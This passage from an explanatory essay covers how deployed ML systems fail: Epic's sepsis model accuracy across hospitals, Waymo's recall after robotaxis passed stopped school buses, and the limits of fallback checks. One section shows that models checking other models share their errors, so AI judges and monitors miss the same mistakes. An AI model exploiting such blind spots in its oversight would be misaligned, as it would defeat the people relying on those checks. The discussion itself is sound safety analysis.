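In 2022 Epic released a second version, which combines many small decision trees and lets a hospital adjust the model using its own past records. The table gives accuracy per hospital stay or emergency visit. The studies define sepsis differently, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Model and setting | Stays or visits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic's own figures | Not given | 0.76–0.83 |
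| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 38,455 | 0.63 |
| Version 1, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Version 2, Epic's own figures | Not given | 0.83–0.86 |
| Version 2 with local tuning, the same four systems | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Version 2 without local tuning, Tufts Medicine, 2024 | 31,951 | 0.86 |
| Version 2 with local training, Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 198,494 | 0.85–0.94, depending on the definition |

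The second version is better than the first, and this time independent researchers confirmed the developer's figures. But to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues still had to set very different thresholds, 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases without any sign that something was wrong.

The share of correct alerts also depends on how common sepsis is. Suppose a model catches 60 percent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of other patients. In a hospital where 7 percent of patients have sepsis, it flags 42 patients with sepsis and 93 without for every 1,000 admitted, so about one alert in three is correct. In a hospital where 2 percent have sepsis, the same model flags 12 with and 98 without, so about one alert in nine is correct.

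Among the patients included in the study, sepsis was more than twice as common in Michigan as at MetroHealth in Cleveland. That difference alone should have made Michigan's alerts correct more often, but only 13 percent of its flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 20 percent at MetroHealth. The model wrongly flagged 17 percent of Michigan's patients without sepsis and only 4 percent of MetroHealth's. Wong and colleagues suggest that patients at specialist centres are more complex and that sepsis which begins in hospital is harder to predict.

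Conditions can vary almost as much inside one organization. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the locally trained model at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis over the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

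Accuracy figures per hospital stay can also overstate how well a model works for staff. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) first used the highest score from the eight hours before onset for each patient who developed sepsis. This method is common, but it requires knowing in advance when sepsis will begin, which doctors can't. When they instead judged the predictions hour by hour, the AUROC at Tufts fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one reduced the AUROC to 0.53, close to guessing, probably because early false alerts silenced later true ones.

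The other two studies found hourly or similar figures of 0.75 or more, but their hospitals had tuned or trained the model locally. That may explain part of the difference, although the studies also calculated their figures differently. None of the three compared tuned and untuned versions in the same hospital.

The results in the four health systems may also be slightly too good. Patients counted as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both, the alert could count as correct even if the patient did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals introduced the new version, so this effect was probably small. They did not study whether the model saved lives.

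According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

### Robotaxis and school buses

Self-driving cars have a stated *operational design domain*. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines this as the conditions in which a driving system is specifically designed to function. These can include weather, places, times of day and types of road. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to state the domain for each area where its cars drove.

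On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into why Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around it while children were getting off.

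Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation:

1. The car stopped or slowed down for the school bus.
2. An existing feature was meant to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses.
3. A new method of predicting what other road users would do led the software to conclude that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
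4. The car drove on to get out of the way, although the stop arm was still out or the red lights were still flashing.

The new prediction method came with a software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. The priority feature was older and had not caused this behaviour before. It was in effect reused software, because its inputs now came from a different predictor. Similarly, improving the Patriot's clock conversion in only some places had caused errors in calculations that used to work. Waymo said only that the prediction method had changed, so the change may have involved a retrained model, new code or both.

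### A new city or a fault in every car?

The recall points to a fault in every car rather than to unfamiliar surroundings, although Waymo had opened its public service in Austin and Atlanta earlier in 2025. The company estimated that all 3,067 vehicles had the defect, and traced it to a release that went to the whole driverless fleet. Stopped school buses were also ordinary traffic in the areas where the cars were meant to drive, so a stated domain based on places and hours would not have excluded them.

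The concentration of reports in two cities is weak evidence that those cities were different. According to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the Austin school district did not hear about the violations from its bus drivers and checked its camera footage only after the Atlanta incident. A district that had no cameras, or never checked the footage, might have had just as many violations.

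However, the August release may not explain all the violations. Waymo linked it to 12 citations issued between 25 September and 14 November. Education Week (2026) reported that Austin counted violations from the first week of classes in August and that Atlanta schools had recorded nine since May. If any of these happened before mid-September, there was probably also an older weakness. NHTSA asked Waymo whether its approach to school buses varied by location or operational design domain. The answer would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

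The agency also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which matters more than mileage because most miles include no stopped bus. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week. At that rate, the 12 citations amount to roughly one per 1.5 million miles. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Even if that is correct, it is weak evidence of how the cars behave around school buses.

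### Whether the correction worked

Waymo installed a correction on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 20 November, the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, though some of these cars may not yet have had the update. In one of those five, the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving in the early morning and late afternoon on school days, which would have narrowed the operational design domain by time of day.

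This explanation cannot account for a violation on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

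In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

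The correction did not end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the period afterwards covered most of a school year, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the weekly rate dropped. Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can calculate that rate without the total. The absence of citations is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus without getting one, as happened in the first event that Waymo linked to the fault.

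### Checking one model with another

A company might add a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. Morikawa and Matsubara propose using at least three redundant components that differ in model type, training data and development team. They think that if the components work independently, a joint error could be unlikely enough to need no further protection.

Recent evidence from language models suggests that condition is hard to meet. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did larger and more accurate models,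 even those with different developers and architectures.

Some of this agreement may be harmless, because one wrong answer may be more plausible than the others, or the answer key may be wrong and both models right. But in the 2026 experiments with AI-written programs, which had to produce correct results, different models also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

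The 60 percent figure covers only the questions that both models get wrong, so it is not the share of one model's mistakes that a second model would miss. Suppose two models each answer 10 percent of questions incorrectly. If their errors are independent and they choose randomly among three wrong answers, the second repeats about 3 percent of the first one's mistakes. If the second instead gets half the questions wrong that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer to 60 percent of those, it repeats 30 percent of the first one's mistakes. Comparing the two models' answers would not reveal these repeated mistakes.

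The problem also affects models that judge other models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that these judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. A developer who chooses a judge only for its high scores may therefore choose one that will miss the same errors as the model it checks.

Evidence about language models does not directly show how often two sepsis models or two driving systems would fail together. But two sepsis models trained on the same billing codes would probably share the mistakes in those codes, even if different companies built them. A check that uses different information, such as a nurse's examination, should be more independent.

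### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

A system can try to recognize inputs that its model was not trained for and pass them to a simpler fallback, instead of checking every answer. The most basic method uses the model's confidence. For example, a program that sorts images into ten categories gives each category a probability, and the system treats an image as unfamiliar if the highest probability is low. But a model can be very confident about inputs unlike any in its training data.

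In 2018 Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant published an improved method called ODIN. It rescales the probabilities and changes the image very slightly, which tends to raise the confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. In one test, with the threshold set to wrongly reject 5 percent of familiar images, the basic method missed 34.7 percent of unfamiliar images and ODIN missed 4.3 percent. These results are old, and the researchers used some unfamiliar images to set up the method, which nobody can do for situations they have not imagined. Images that differ only slightly from the training data are also much harder to detect.

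A system that misses only 4.3 percent of unfamiliar inputs can still be awkward to use when such inputs are rare, because most of the inputs it rejects are familiar. If 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a million inputs include 1,000 unfamiliar ones, of which the system catches 957. It also rejects 49,950 familiar inputs, or about 52 for every unfamiliar one it catches. Raising or lowering the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, as it did for Hakuto-R's check on its rangefinder.

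Epic's second version has a much simpler rule, which is to exclude scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count. Epic found those scores unreliable, and Wong and colleagues followed its recommendation. Between 10 and 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, began in that hour with no blood count available. The rule is easy to understand and test, but the hospital has to rely on its staff alone for those patients.

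The fallback also has to work. Morikawa and Matsubara describe a separate safety monitor that stops the system or substitutes a safe output when it detects danger. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, engineers can apply the strict safety requirements to it instead of to the learned component. A robotaxi's monitor could keep the car from moving while a school bus's stop arm is out, but it would still have to recognize the stop arm, probably with another trained model. On 12 January the Waymo car stopped and requested help, as such designs intend, but the person serving as the fallback gave the wrong answer.

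Detecting unfamiliar inputs would probably not have prevented the behaviour behind the recall. The cars had already stopped or slowed for the bus, so their software had apparently identified the need to do so. It then misinterpreted a fairly ordinary scene.

### Rules for local testing and later changes

Regulators have started to write rules for models that change after approval. In December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices that use AI. In such a plan, a manufacturer can describe future changes, explain how it will test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The plan can cover local tuning, and it should state whether a change will be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals.

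This is more flexible than the proven-in-use rules, under which a retrained model must start its record again. But it applies only to software that counts as a medical device, and it depends on the manufacturer choosing good tests. Hospitals also have to do their own checks. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the sepsis model locally, and note that health systems often introduce such tools without this step.

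The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a second version of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. The agency asks developers to define the learned component's operational design domain, show that the training and test data represent that domain, and monitor whether the component stays inside it. The guidance covers models that stop learning before approval, not models that keep adapting in flight.

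For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, also published in 2024, adds requirements for AI to the existing standards on malfunctions and on the safety of the intended functionality. It covers how training data is selected and checked, the safety argument for the finished model, and monitoring after release. Manufacturers can choose whether to follow it. US federal law does not require them to get driving software approved before release, and NHTSA usually acts only after a problem has appeared. Regulators can also limit the conditions in which cars may drive themselves after the software is released. California has barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after three drove into restricted construction zones, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

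Local testing is harder for small hospitals than these rules suggest. The small rural hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues had only 102 cases of sepsis between them in five and a half months. If a model caught 60 percent of those, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 50 to 70 percent, too wide to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one. The hospitals could pool their results with other hospitals, but they would first have to show that their patients were similar enough.
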